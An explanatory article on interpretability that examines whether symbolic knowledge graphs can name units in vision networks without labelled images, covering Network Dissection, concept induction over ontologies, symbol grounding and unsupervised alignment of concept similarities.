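# Whether symbolic knowledge graphs can ground neural network concepts without labelled training images

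## How labelled images give names to network units

A neural network for vision turns an image into a prediction by passing numbers through layers, each containing many units. A unit is a measurable component of the network, which may be a single neuron, a channel (a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image), or a feature that researchers extract from a layer's activity afterwards. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Nobody assigns meanings to units during training, but some come to respond to things that people have words for. One network learned to sort photographs into scene types, such as kitchen or coast, from scene labels alone, but unit 13 in a late layer responds to table lamps.

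To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run images through the trained network and record the unit's activations. These probing images need not be the ones the network was trained on. If the unit responds to lamps, the name "lamp" usually comes from people who marked the lamps in a large set of images beforehand.

The labels at issue are therefore the ones researchers use to interpret a trained network, which may itself have learned without labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) interpreted several networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures and video, but they needed heavily labelled images to probe them. Some researchers now propose to take the names from a knowledge graph, a store of facts written in symbols, instead of from labelled images. Such a graph would have to replace the Network Dissection method.

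### From activations to a name

The method applies to convolutional networks, whose channels each produce a grid of activations, one for every position in the image. The researcher runs every image of a labelled collection called Broden through the network and stores these grids. For each channel $k$ the researcher then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images:

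$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The grids are coarser than the images, so the method enlarges each one to image size by interpolation and keeps the pixels where the activation reaches $T_k$. The result is a mask $M_k(x)$, the region of image $x$ where the channel is unusually active. Broden supplies a second mask, $L_c(x)$, with the pixels that show concept $c$. The score for the pair is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images:

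$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$. Otherwise a lamp channel's score would fall when it responded to lamps in images where nobody had labelled any objects. If the score exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept. If several concepts pass, the channel is named after the one with the highest score.

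Suppose a channel's masks cover 50,000 pixels in total and annotators marked 30,000 pixels as lamp. If 8,000 pixels lie in both, the union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 8,000 = 72,000 and the IoU is 8,000 / 72,000, or about 0.11, so the channel gets the name "lamp". It would still get the name with an overlap of only 3,100 pixels, since 3,100 / 76,900 is just above the 0.04 threshold. In that case, about 94% of the area where the channel is most active shows something other than a lamp, and the channel misses about 90% of the lamp pixels.

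That threshold is low, partly because a mask that covers 0.5% of positions cannot overlap much with a concept that covers a large share of the pictures. Broden's eleven colour names divide all the pixels among them, an average of 9% each, so a channel that fired only on one average colour would score roughly 0.5 / 9, or 0.055. Objects allow higher scores, but even good matches score low. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show thirty selected units with names such as "dog", "train" and "airplane", with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

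Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using 0.04 to compare networks, but gives much less reason to trust the name of a unit that barely passes.

### The Broden collection

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, merges five earlier collections: ADE (scenes, objects and parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. Most labels are pixel-level outlines, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

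| Category | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the total as 1,197 classes. The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. According to the same paper, software assigned the colour names, so even this collection was not labelled entirely by people.

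Merging Broden's sources took considerable judgement. The compilers reduced every label to an English word, joined synonyms, dropped positions such as "left" and "top", blocked 29 overly general synonyms ("machine" for "car") and discarded any class with fewer than ten images. A black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" gets the separate labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden therefore reflects decisions about which concepts exist and which words mean the same thing, but it has no way to record that a leg is part of a cat.

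### What the 2017 study found

Bau and colleagues tested the names on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that had been trained to recognise types of scene. They showed paid raters fifteen images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, these were 194 of the 256 units, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements show how the vocabulary affects the result. A unit that people described as responding to horizontal lines was automatically named "crosswalk", and one that they took for a window detector was named "chequered".

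The networks in the study date from 2012 to 2015. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts appeared in the late ones. Networks trained on scenes had a greater number of distinct concepts than networks trained on objects, perhaps because one scene contains many objects.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether single units deserve names. They replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information and that the next layer could undo. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. If every direction in the layer's activation space were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found the same drop in a standard ResNet-50, a later classifier. They found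 no drop in two models that lacked the activation function, which sets negative values to zero in the standard model, at the point of measurement. In one of the two, rotation even raised the number of interpretable units. So whether a single channel is a natural thing to name or an arbitrary choice depends on the architecture.

### Where marked pictures run out

Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit scores badly if it responds to something absent from Broden, however clear its behaviour is. The method therefore cannot distinguish an uninterpretable unit from one whose concept is missing from the list. Broden's sources mostly show everyday places and things, so its coverage is weakest in specialist fields. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls predefined, annotated concepts restrictive where the relevant visual cues are local,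 entangled, specific to one dataset, or not fully known in advance.

Extending the list of concepts costs money. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, say that a comprehensive set of concepts with matching labelled images is difficult to obtain in general. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, call it impractical to build one for every application. Broden outlines concepts only in its own images, so they had to use a segmentation model to outline the same concepts in COCO-Stuff, another collection of everyday photographs.

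*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three human raters judge one concept on every image of a standard test set would cost about $600. The raters would give yes-or-no answers for one name of one unit, without outlining the concept in the images. Choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically reduced the cost to $0.72, but this covers only checking a name somebody has already proposed. In a pilot, the raters made mistakes on about 13% of judgements.

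Another weakness is that, even with more labels, an IoU score measures only the statistical association between a unit's activation and the presence of a concept. Showing that the network uses the concept takes an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher switches the unit off and observes how the output changes.

### What has replaced it

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-drawn masks of their earlier method with masks that a segmentation network drew on new images. They also loosened the cut-off from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1% and tested each unit against 1,825 concepts. Researchers can now test units on images that no person has marked, but the segmentation network itself was trained on human-labelled ADE20K images, and the vocabulary is still fixed. The network's masks are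 also less exact than human ones. Their average IoU against human outlines was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a modest score for a unit may partly reflect bad masks.

Some current methods have a language model describe the images that activate a unit most. Others match units to words using models trained on pairs of images and text, which need no concept labels. Segmentation models that accept arbitrary words reduce the reliance on a fixed vocabulary, though *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports that computer memory limits how many concepts they can test.

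Oikarinen and colleagues compared these families on two image classifiers. They used an image-text model to judge where each unit's proposed concept was present across a whole test set, and correlated those judgements with the unit's activations. A perfect match would score 1. Network Dissection scored 0.12 on a ResNet-50 and 0.03 on a vision transformer, a newer design. The best method that gave each unit a single concept scored 0.24 and 0.30. It had learned its names from the same image-text model that judged the concepts.

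The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection. The classifiers had learned ImageNet categories, many of them animal species that Broden lacks, and the transformer units do not produce the spatial maps that the method requires. Oikarinen and colleagues think it might do better on early layers or on scene classifiers. They then had human raters judge the five leading methods, and the best one averaged only about 0.19. Rater error may explain some of the shortfall. Still, current methods normally fit names to units only loosely, and any graph-based method should be held to that standard rather than to perfection.

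Broden still serves as a benchmark. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) evaluates its new method by counting how many Broden concepts it recovers. The method finds 208 distinct concepts in the classifier Inception-v3, compared with 50 for principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique.

### Directions, features and graphs

A concept need not correspond to a single channel. A concept activation vector is the direction in a layer's activation space that best separates examples of a concept from other inputs. Lee and colleagues describe finding one for stripes by feeding the network images with and without stripes, collecting the layer's activations, and training a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Moving an image's activations slightly along this vector shows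 how far stripes push the network towards an answer such as "zebra". Tokas and colleagues object that the vector shifts whenever somebody changes the examples.

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without concept examples. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. In a common form it turns an activation vector $a$ into features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the original as $\hat a = Vf + d$. Training minimises

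$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero. Each feature counts as a unit and has an activation for every input. The autoencoder finds these units without labels but does not name them.

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which entities and concepts are nodes and named relations between them are edges. Each fact is a triple of two nodes and the relation that joins them:

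- (table lamp, is a kind of, lamp)
- (lamp, has part, lampshade)
- (lamp, is used for, lighting)

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with logical rules from which a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions. For example, a rule might state that anything that is both a long train and a freight train is a long freight train. If a picture is described as both, the reasoner can add that it is a long freight train. The simplest ontology is a class hierarchy, which states only which classes are subclasses of others. Of the three triples above, only the first would belong in a class hierarchy.

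A graph can hold far more concepts than Broden, and it records the relations that Broden leaves out. But none of the three triples contains image data, so a graph can be used to name a unit only after something connects particular images to its nodes. In Broden, the annotators' outlines connected images to concepts.

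## The case for a knowledge graph as the reference

The main advocates of naming units from a knowledge graph are Pascal Hitzler of Kansas State University and his colleagues. They come from research on the Semantic Web, which develops formats and logics that let programs combine data from many sources. Their early work tried to explain a network's answers rather than its units. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, argued that background knowledge makes such explanations shorter. Suppose a network gives the answer $r$ whenever an image shows an oak and meets some condition $q$, and also whenever it shows a maple and meets $q$:

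$$\text{oak} \wedge q \to r \qquad\qquad \text{maple} \wedge q \to r$$

If an ontology lists oaks and maples as trees, a program can merge the rules $\text{oak} \wedge q \to r$ and $\text{maple} \wedge q \to r$ into $\text{tree} \wedge q \to r$. The merged rule is easier to read, but it also covers birches, which neither original rule mentions. Somebody still has to test whether it holds for trees other than oaks and maples.

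The group later turned to the units themselves. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, set four requirements for a method that names them:

- Nobody should hand-pick the candidate concepts.
- The pool of concepts should include relations between them, and the method should make use of those relations.
- The method should itself be open to inspection.
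- Users should be able to understand the concepts without knowing anything about deep learning.

### A larger pool of concepts

Dalal and colleagues object that most methods choose from a small set of categories that people selected in advance. They call the assumption that these categories suit the network "an as-yet unfounded conjecture". They also warn of confirmation bias, since researchers who test only the concepts they expect cannot find any others. Dalal and colleagues instead use a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia, some 1,700 times as many as Broden's 1,197. The 20,000 most common English words would also make a large pool, but they think such a list is too coarse for fields like gene studies or medical diagnosis.

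A larger pool makes it less likely that a unit with a clear meaning goes unnamed. But the conjecture they criticise applies to Wikipedia as well. Its editors created categories to organise articles, and nothing guarantees that a network divides images the same way. A unit might respond to a mixture of shading and texture that no article describes. A very large pool also makes it more likely that some class fits a unit's example images by coincidence, so the name needs a stricter test on new images.

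In practice, the pool was also smaller than 2 million. Annotators had listed the objects in each image for ADE20K, one of the collections that went into Broden, and software matched those names letter for letter with the names of classes. A class could apply to an image only if it matched a listed object or stood above a matching class in the hierarchy. If the annotators wrote "lamp", no class for a particular kind of lamp could be used to name a unit, even though the hierarchy might contain dozens of them.

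Using a knowledge graph still involves some hand-picking. According to Dalal and colleagues, everything in their procedure can be automated except the choice of a suitable ontology. Researchers no longer choose the individual concepts, but they do choose the graph, and other people have already decided what goes into it.

### Relations that do some of the work

The 2017 experiments show that relations can add concepts missing from the image annotations. Sarker and colleagues used the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which has about 25,000 terms, and a program that searches for a logical description true of one set of pictures and false of another. They gave the program three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, with a list of the objects in each. One description it found was that the outdoor pictures contain a "transitway". No annotator had used that word, but all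 three outdoor pictures contained a road, which SUMO lists as a kind of transitway.

The same search also produced a much stranger answer, that the outdoor pictures contain a "self-connected object", which is SUMO's term for any object that is in one piece. Roads qualify, so Sarker and colleagues accept the answer as correct within SUMO. But shelves qualify too, and two of the indoor pictures contained them. The description separates the two sets only because the program could not infer from SUMO that the indoor objects are also self-connected.

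Another experiment compared warehouses with workrooms. The program's explanation was that the warehouses contain neither furniture nor industrial supplies. Sarker and colleagues point out that SUMO does not classify a shelf as furniture. If it did, the explanation would be false of any warehouse picture with a shelf in it. The explanation would then have to change because SUMO's curators had classified shelves differently, even though the pictures and the classifier's answers were the same.

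The group later moved to a much larger graph, but one with fewer kinds of relation. The Wikipedia graph is only a class hierarchy, so, like Broden, it cannot express that a leg is part of a cat. Logical descriptions can in principle use much richer relations, but Dalal and colleagues say that DL-Learner, the program from the 2017 experiments, does not scale to a hierarchy of this size. They instead use ECII, a faster program that searches heuristically. Their requirement that relations contribute is therefore met only for the relation between a class and its subclasses.

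### An explanation that people can inspect

A researcher who uses a language model to name a unit is explaining one black box with another. A symbolic program instead derives the name from recorded facts by logical steps that a person can check. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, call this a white-box method. They compare six families of methods on six features, including white-box reasoning and the use of large background knowledge. Their own approach has all six features, and no other family fully has more than two.

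However, they chose the features themselves, and the list does not include whether people find the names easy to understand. In their own study, paid raters found concepts from the black-box language model GPT-4 more comprehensible than concepts from ECII, and explanations written by humans were better than both. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) attributes ECII's weakness to its limited background knowledge, whereas GPT-4 can draw on common sense. The group requires both inspectability and comprehensibility, but a user may be able to check every step that led to a name and still find the name unhelpful.

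Checking the steps also does not establish that the starting facts are true. When Sarker and colleagues compared pictures of markets with pictures of warehouses and workrooms, the program concluded that the markets differed by containing a "sentient agent", which in these pictures meant people. But one warehouse picture shows a man driving a forklift. He was missing from the annotations, so the program reached a false conclusion by valid reasoning.

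Sarker and colleagues see an advantage in that a person who reads the explanation could notice the missing man and correct it. That is a fair point, and a language model's answer would be much harder to trace to a particular mistake. But somebody has to look at the picture to find the mistake. The advantage also shrinks if software supplies the facts, and Sarker and colleagues already expected to use object-recognition software for this. A reader could then see that the program had relied on a list without a man in it, but not why the software had missed him. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) make this objection to labels from vision-language models, which they say inherit the opacity of the model that produced them. The objection applies equally to a logical program that takes such labels as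 input.

### Scientific knowledge as the reference

*Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (d'Aquin and Klochko, 2025) treats interpretation as relating a network's features to what people already know about a subject. People usually do this by hand, and their judgements are subjective. D'Aquin and Klochko instead measure how accurately facts from a knowledge graph predict whether a unit's activation is high or low. The score depends on the graph, so a unit that looks meaningless against a general encyclopedia might score well against a graph of chemical properties.

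This argument is strongest in the sciences, where researchers have spent decades agreeing on definitions and measurements. A graph can store the electron affinity of a chemical element as a number, although no annotator could outline it in a picture. But the knowledge must already be in a graph, which d'Aquin and Klochko state as a condition of their method. For their study of materials, they relied on a graph that a related project was still building. In many fields, the choice will be between paying people to label data and paying people to encode knowledge. Encoding may well be the better investment, since one graph can serve many networks.

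D'Aquin and Klochko also see a use for failures. If the graph cannot describe a unit, either the extraction method has failed or the graph is incomplete. In the second case, the unit could point to knowledge that nobody has yet formalised. Network Dissection leaves a similar ambiguity when a unit matches nothing in Broden. The unit may also have no short description in any vocabulary, and a low score does not distinguish between these cases. To show that the graph had a gap, researchers would have to add the missing facts and find that they predict the unit's activation on new inputs.

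### Graphs that display a network's own features

Some recent papers use the term "knowledge graph" for a display of what researchers have measured in a network. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, present a tool of this kind called BAGEL. Its nodes are the classes that a network predicts, such as "husky", and concepts such as "snow". For each pair, the tool first calculates how often the concept occurs in the dataset's images of that class:

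$$p_{\text{dataset}}(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}$$

Here $N_y$ is the number of images in class $y$, and $N_{y,c}$ is the number of those showing concept $c$. Chorna and colleagues then train a simple classifier to predict from a layer's activations whether an image shows the concept, and average its predicted probabilities over the class. BAGEL draws an edge if either this average or the share of the class's images showing the concept reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. If 60 of 100 husky pictures show snow but the average prediction from a layer is only 0.4, the edge is blue, which marks a bias in the data that the layer has not reproduced. The edge is red if the average prediction reaches the threshold but the share of images does not. In one network that distinguished huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red edges.

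Some red edges may be artefacts, because the classifiers' training gives the images with a concept the same total weight as the images without it, which tends to raise the predicted probability of rare concepts. More importantly, an edge between "husky" and "snow" describes one dataset and one network rather than huskies in general, so nobody could use it to interpret a different network. The concept names come from annotations or from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, rather than from the graph.

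Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, build a graph from a language model instead. They run a biology textbook through the model, keep the sparse autoencoder features specific to biology, and connect features that tend to be active in the same passages. The strength of a connection is an IoU, with passages in place of pixels. If one feature is active in 40 passages, another in 30, and both in 20, the strength is 20 / 50, or 0.4. A second graph traces how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. Software then writes a label for each edge. Winnicki and colleagues say that theirs is an internal graph, not a graph of facts about the world.

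The graph in *OCCAM* (2026) is also a record of results. Its nodes stand for images, predicted classes, concepts, and evidence from image-editing experiments. All these graphs may help people navigate a large number of measurements, but they cannot serve as an independent reference, because comparing a unit with them would mean comparing the network with itself.

### A graph contains no images

A reference graph is independent of the network, but nothing in it indicates which images show a lamp. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the general difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked how symbols can have meaning for a system that manipulates them only by their shape.

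Harnad imagines a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the person cannot read. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, and a purely symbolic program is in much the same position.

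Harnad argued that working out which things a symbol refers to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He therefore objected to the usual reply that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects them to the world in the right way, since it leaves out how to make that connection. He added that if the words in the dictionary's definitions were already connected in the right way, we would hardly need the words they define. Similarly, if researchers could reliably connect every image to the right nodes in a knowledge graph, they would already have a labelled dataset, and the graph would add only the relations between the labels.

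Harnad proposed grounding the simplest symbols in detectors that pick out members of a category from sensory input, and he thought neural networks might learn such detectors. Researchers who interpret networks start with detectors that have no names. Their task is easier than Harnad's in one respect, because the person who reads the name "lamp" already knows what a lamp is, so the graph needs no understanding of its own. It needs only a correct link between a given input and a node, and researchers have used four kinds of link.

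An annotation records what an input contains. For instance, annotators listed a door in one ADE20K image, and Dalal and colleagues used that entry to link the image to the class "door". This link still requires human labels, although listing the objects in an image takes less work than outlining them.

Researchers can search for images that match a node in the graph. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) define concepts with a knowledge graph and collect examples from Wikimedia. Nobody has to label images for the study, but a search by name usually relies on captions, tags or categories that people wrote earlier for other purposes.

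Some inputs come with an identifier that points to their own entry in the graph. D'Aquin and Klochko use biographies of painters from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. Each text already belongs to a particular painter's entry, so nobody has to judge what it contains. An ordinary photograph, however, has no such entry. The identifier also links the text to everything the graph records about the painter, even if the biography does not mention it.

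Finally, software can use fixed formulas to measure properties such as contrast or texture direction from the pixels. In their study of agricultural images, Dalal and colleagues store such measurements in a graph as facts about parts of each image. This requires neither annotators nor a second trained network, but the measurements describe how coarse or regular a surface looks, not whether it belongs to a lamp.

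## Whether relations between concepts can fix their meaning without examples

Each of these links connects an input to a node before anyone names a unit, but in principle researchers might not need links. Suppose a network's activations for dogs are similar to those for cats and unlike those for aeroplanes, and the graph also places "dog" near "cat" and far from "aeroplane". If the two patterns match in only one way, the relations alone determine the names, without labelled images.

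Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary, but here the similarities between the network's own concepts provide a second pattern to compare with the dictionary. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) connects this idea with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined someone saying "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could refer to the animal, its ears or the colour of its fur, so pointing does not settle the meaning. Quine suggested that a word's place in a whole system of concepts might settle it.

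### Matching two patterns of similarity

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) start with $N$ groups of images and $N$ words, and withhold which word belongs to which group. They use a vision model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and average the embeddings in each group. They do the same for short texts about each word, using a language model.

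This gives two matrices. $X_{ij}$ is the similarity between image groups $i$ and $j$, and $Y_{kl}$ is the similarity between words $k$ and $l$. A program then looks for the assignment $\pi$ of words to groups that makes the matrices agree best, for example by minimising the squared differences:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \left(X_{ij} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

No term in this sum compares a picture with a word. For a small example, take these made-up similarities:

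| Words | Similarity | Image groups | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.80 | A, C | 0.70 |
| dog, aeroplane | 0.20 | A, B | 0.15 |
| cat, aeroplane | 0.10 | B, C | 0.05 |

If A is "dog", B is "aeroplane" and C is "cat", the squared differences add up to 0.015, counting each pair once. Swapping "dog" and "cat" raises the total only to 0.035, while every assignment that misplaces "aeroplane" gives at least 0.675. The relations therefore identify "aeroplane" much more securely than they distinguish "dog" from "cat", which depends on whether dogs or cats are slightly more like aeroplanes.

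Finding the best assignment is also difficult. Ten concepts have about 3.6 million possible assignments, which a computer can check one by one, but 100 concepts have about $10^{158}$. A nearly optimal assignment is often useless. In a ten-class test by Schnaus and colleagues, the best assignment named every class correctly, while two fast programs that stopped at local optima averaged 33.5% and 38% accuracy.

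### Results with real concepts

Roads and Love compared word vectors learned from web pages with a system built from Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures. They sampled up to 10,000 ways of matching the concepts in the two systems at each level of accuracy, and checked whether more accurate matchings made the similarities between concepts correlate more strongly across the systems. They did not search for the best matching. The rank correlation between accuracy and the strength of this agreement was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. A larger vocabulary takes more work to label, but it also gives each concept a more distinctive pattern of relations.

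The task is harder than these correlations suggest. A random assignment gets one concept right on average, regardless of the number of concepts, so almost all the assignments in a search among 300 concepts are bad. Some bad assignments can score higher than the correct one, and Roads and Love found that this happens more often in small sets. Mistakes between similar concepts are also hard to detect. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as two fruits, lowered the correlation by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds.

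Schnaus and colleagues searched for the best assignment. Their most successful vision model was DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. With it, they matched 80% of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and all ten in a sharper collection with the same classes. Random matching would get 10% right on average. For larger problems, they selected the classes on which vision and language agreed best, and accuracy was often high with fewer than about 40 classes. But this selection requires knowing the correct pairs, so these results do not show how the method would perform on an arbitrary list of concepts.

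The same pairs of concepts may be the most similar in both a vision model and a language model, but the two models may measure similarity on different scales. *RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) therefore replaces each similarity with its rank among all the pairs. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 15% to 79%. However, the vision model in this test was CLIP, which had already learned from captioned images. On chest X-rays, accuracy ranged from 23% to 65% depending on the vision model, compared with 10% or less for the older method.

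Nearly all these experiments still needed labels. Averaging the embeddings of dog images requires knowing which images show the same kind of thing, and the researchers took these groups from the datasets' class labels, withholding only the groups' names. In their main experiments, Roads and Love built the image system entirely from class labels that people, software or both had attached to the pictures. They also tried embeddings computed from pixels and still found fairly strong alignment, but they used ImageNet's labels to choose one image per class.

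Schnaus and colleagues removed this dependence in one experiment by using a clustering program to form ten groups of CIFAR-10 images. They then matched the groups to the ten class names and gave every image its group's name. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of images correctly, but the same vision model reached only 37.3% with another language model. A user would also need to know in advance how many groups to form and which ten names to consider. Zhao and colleagues tested how bad groups affect matching by moving 40% of each class's images into other classes. Matching accuracy fell from 79% to 69% on CIFAR-100 and from 74% to 42% on ImageNet-100.

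*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports similar limits for aligning individual images and captions without pairs. The alignment recovered the coarse arrangement of concepts but not exact matches. On average, 15.4% of candidates ranked closer than the correct match, or about 154 in a set of 1,000 captions. The figure was 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs.

A few examples may therefore help more than a better search. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of image-text pairs to find a rough alignment, then refines it with unpaired data. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that when reliable pairs are available, using them is often simpler and more practical.

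Some methods need no matched pairs but still rely on more than structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) matches classes between two knowledge graphs by comparing the sparse autoencoder features that they activate in a language model. On a scale where 1 means that the correct class always ranks first, the method scored 0.976 on one pair of graphs. But the language model received the classes' names, which groups of images lack, along with examples of the classes' members. Simply comparing the text scored 0.936.

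### Ties in a taxonomy

The image experiments used word embeddings, which give nearly every pair of words its own similarity. A class hierarchy is much less detailed. For example, a taxonomy might have two branches, "animal" with the leaves "dog" and "cat", and "furniture" with the leaves "sofa" and "table". Leaves on the same branch are two steps apart, and leaves on different branches are four.

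Now suppose a network has four groups of activations, A to D, where A resembles B, C resembles D, and all other pairs are equally unlike. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the leaves to the groups. An assignment fits perfectly if it keeps the two animals together and the two pieces of furniture together. The animals can go to either pair of groups, and the two leaves on each branch can go in either order:

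$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

The relations rule out 16 of the 24 assignments. The other eight fit equally well, but only one is correct. Choosing at random from those eight gets one leaf in four right on average, no better than choosing from all 24. The researcher learns that A and B belong together, but not whether they are animals or furniture. The number of assignments that fit equally well grows quickly with the size of the taxonomy, reaching about $10^{72}$ for a regular one with ten branches of ten leaves each.

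Zhao and colleagues prove that the best assignment is unique and correct if no two pairs of concepts are equally similar and both models rank the pairs by similarity in the same order. The small taxonomy does not meet the first condition, since its six pairs of leaves have only two distinct distances. Converting distances to ranks does not help, because equal distances get equal ranks.

Additional relations can break them. In each row below, one fact joins the taxonomy, and the graph records that relation for no other leaves:

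| Added fact | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Dogs and cats are alive | 4 |
| Dogs chase cats | 2 |
| Dogs and sofas often appear together | 2 |
| Dogs lie on sofas | 1 |

"Dogs lie on sofas" helps most to fix the concepts' meanings because it connects the two branches and has a direction. If the relation were "appear together", which has no direction, it would still hold after swapping dogs with sofas and cats with tables.

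But a fact in the graph helps only if researchers can measure the same relation in the network. To use "lies on", they would need to know which groups of images it connects, perhaps from software that checks which object is above another. That information already links images to the relation, so the method no longer relies on structure alone. Even if only one matching fits, it can be wrong if the network groups things differently from the graph. Schnaus and colleagues note that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may appear only in language, in which case no images would match them.

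### Correct reasoning with the wrong concepts

A closely related problem arises in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network recognises concepts in an input and a logical program derives an answer from them. Training usually corrects only the final answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives correct answers using the wrong concepts.

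One example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network might activate "red light" for pedestrians as well, and the car would still stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, because the car could then drive into a pedestrian that the network has classified as a red light.

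Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, allows an even more complete failure. Suppose a hall light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A network looks at photographs of the switches, and its training data state only whether the light is on. The network might mistake up for down and down for up:

| Actual positions | Positions according to the network | Light in both cases |
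|---|---|---|
| down, down | up, up | off |
| down, up | up, down | on |
| up, down | down, up | on |
| up, up | down, down | off |

A network that reads every up switch as down and every down switch as up still satisfies the exclusive-or rule for two switches in all four cases. If 1 stands for up and 0 for down, this is because $(1-a) \oplus (1-b) = a \oplus b$.

The concepts are identifiable only if the intended reading is the only one the network can learn that achieves the best possible training score. According to Marconato and colleagues, this depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss function, which scores the network's answers during training.

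In the switch example, 16 mappings satisfy the light rule if the network can map each pair of positions to any other pair, because each of the four pairs has two readings that predict the same state of the light. If the network must use the same detector for both switches, the only readings left are the correct one and the one that swaps up and down. A second rule, that a bell rings when both switches are up, eliminates the swapped reading only if some training photograph shows both switches in the same position. Otherwise the bell never rings, and both readings fit the photographs.

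Proposed remedies change one or more of these factors by revising the rules, training the network on several tasks at once, restricting its architecture, or making it reconstruct the input from the concepts. Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies that don't need much annotation is still an open problem.

A few labelled examples can be enough when there are few concepts. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, train a network on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. A sum of 10 fits nine ordered pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), so a network could read every such pair as (8, 2) and still get the sum right. They supply one labelled picture of each digit and favour solutions that resemble those pictures. Accuracy on individual digits was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method without the labelled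 pictures. However, handwritten digits are unusually uniform, and one picture would be much less representative of the concept "furniture".

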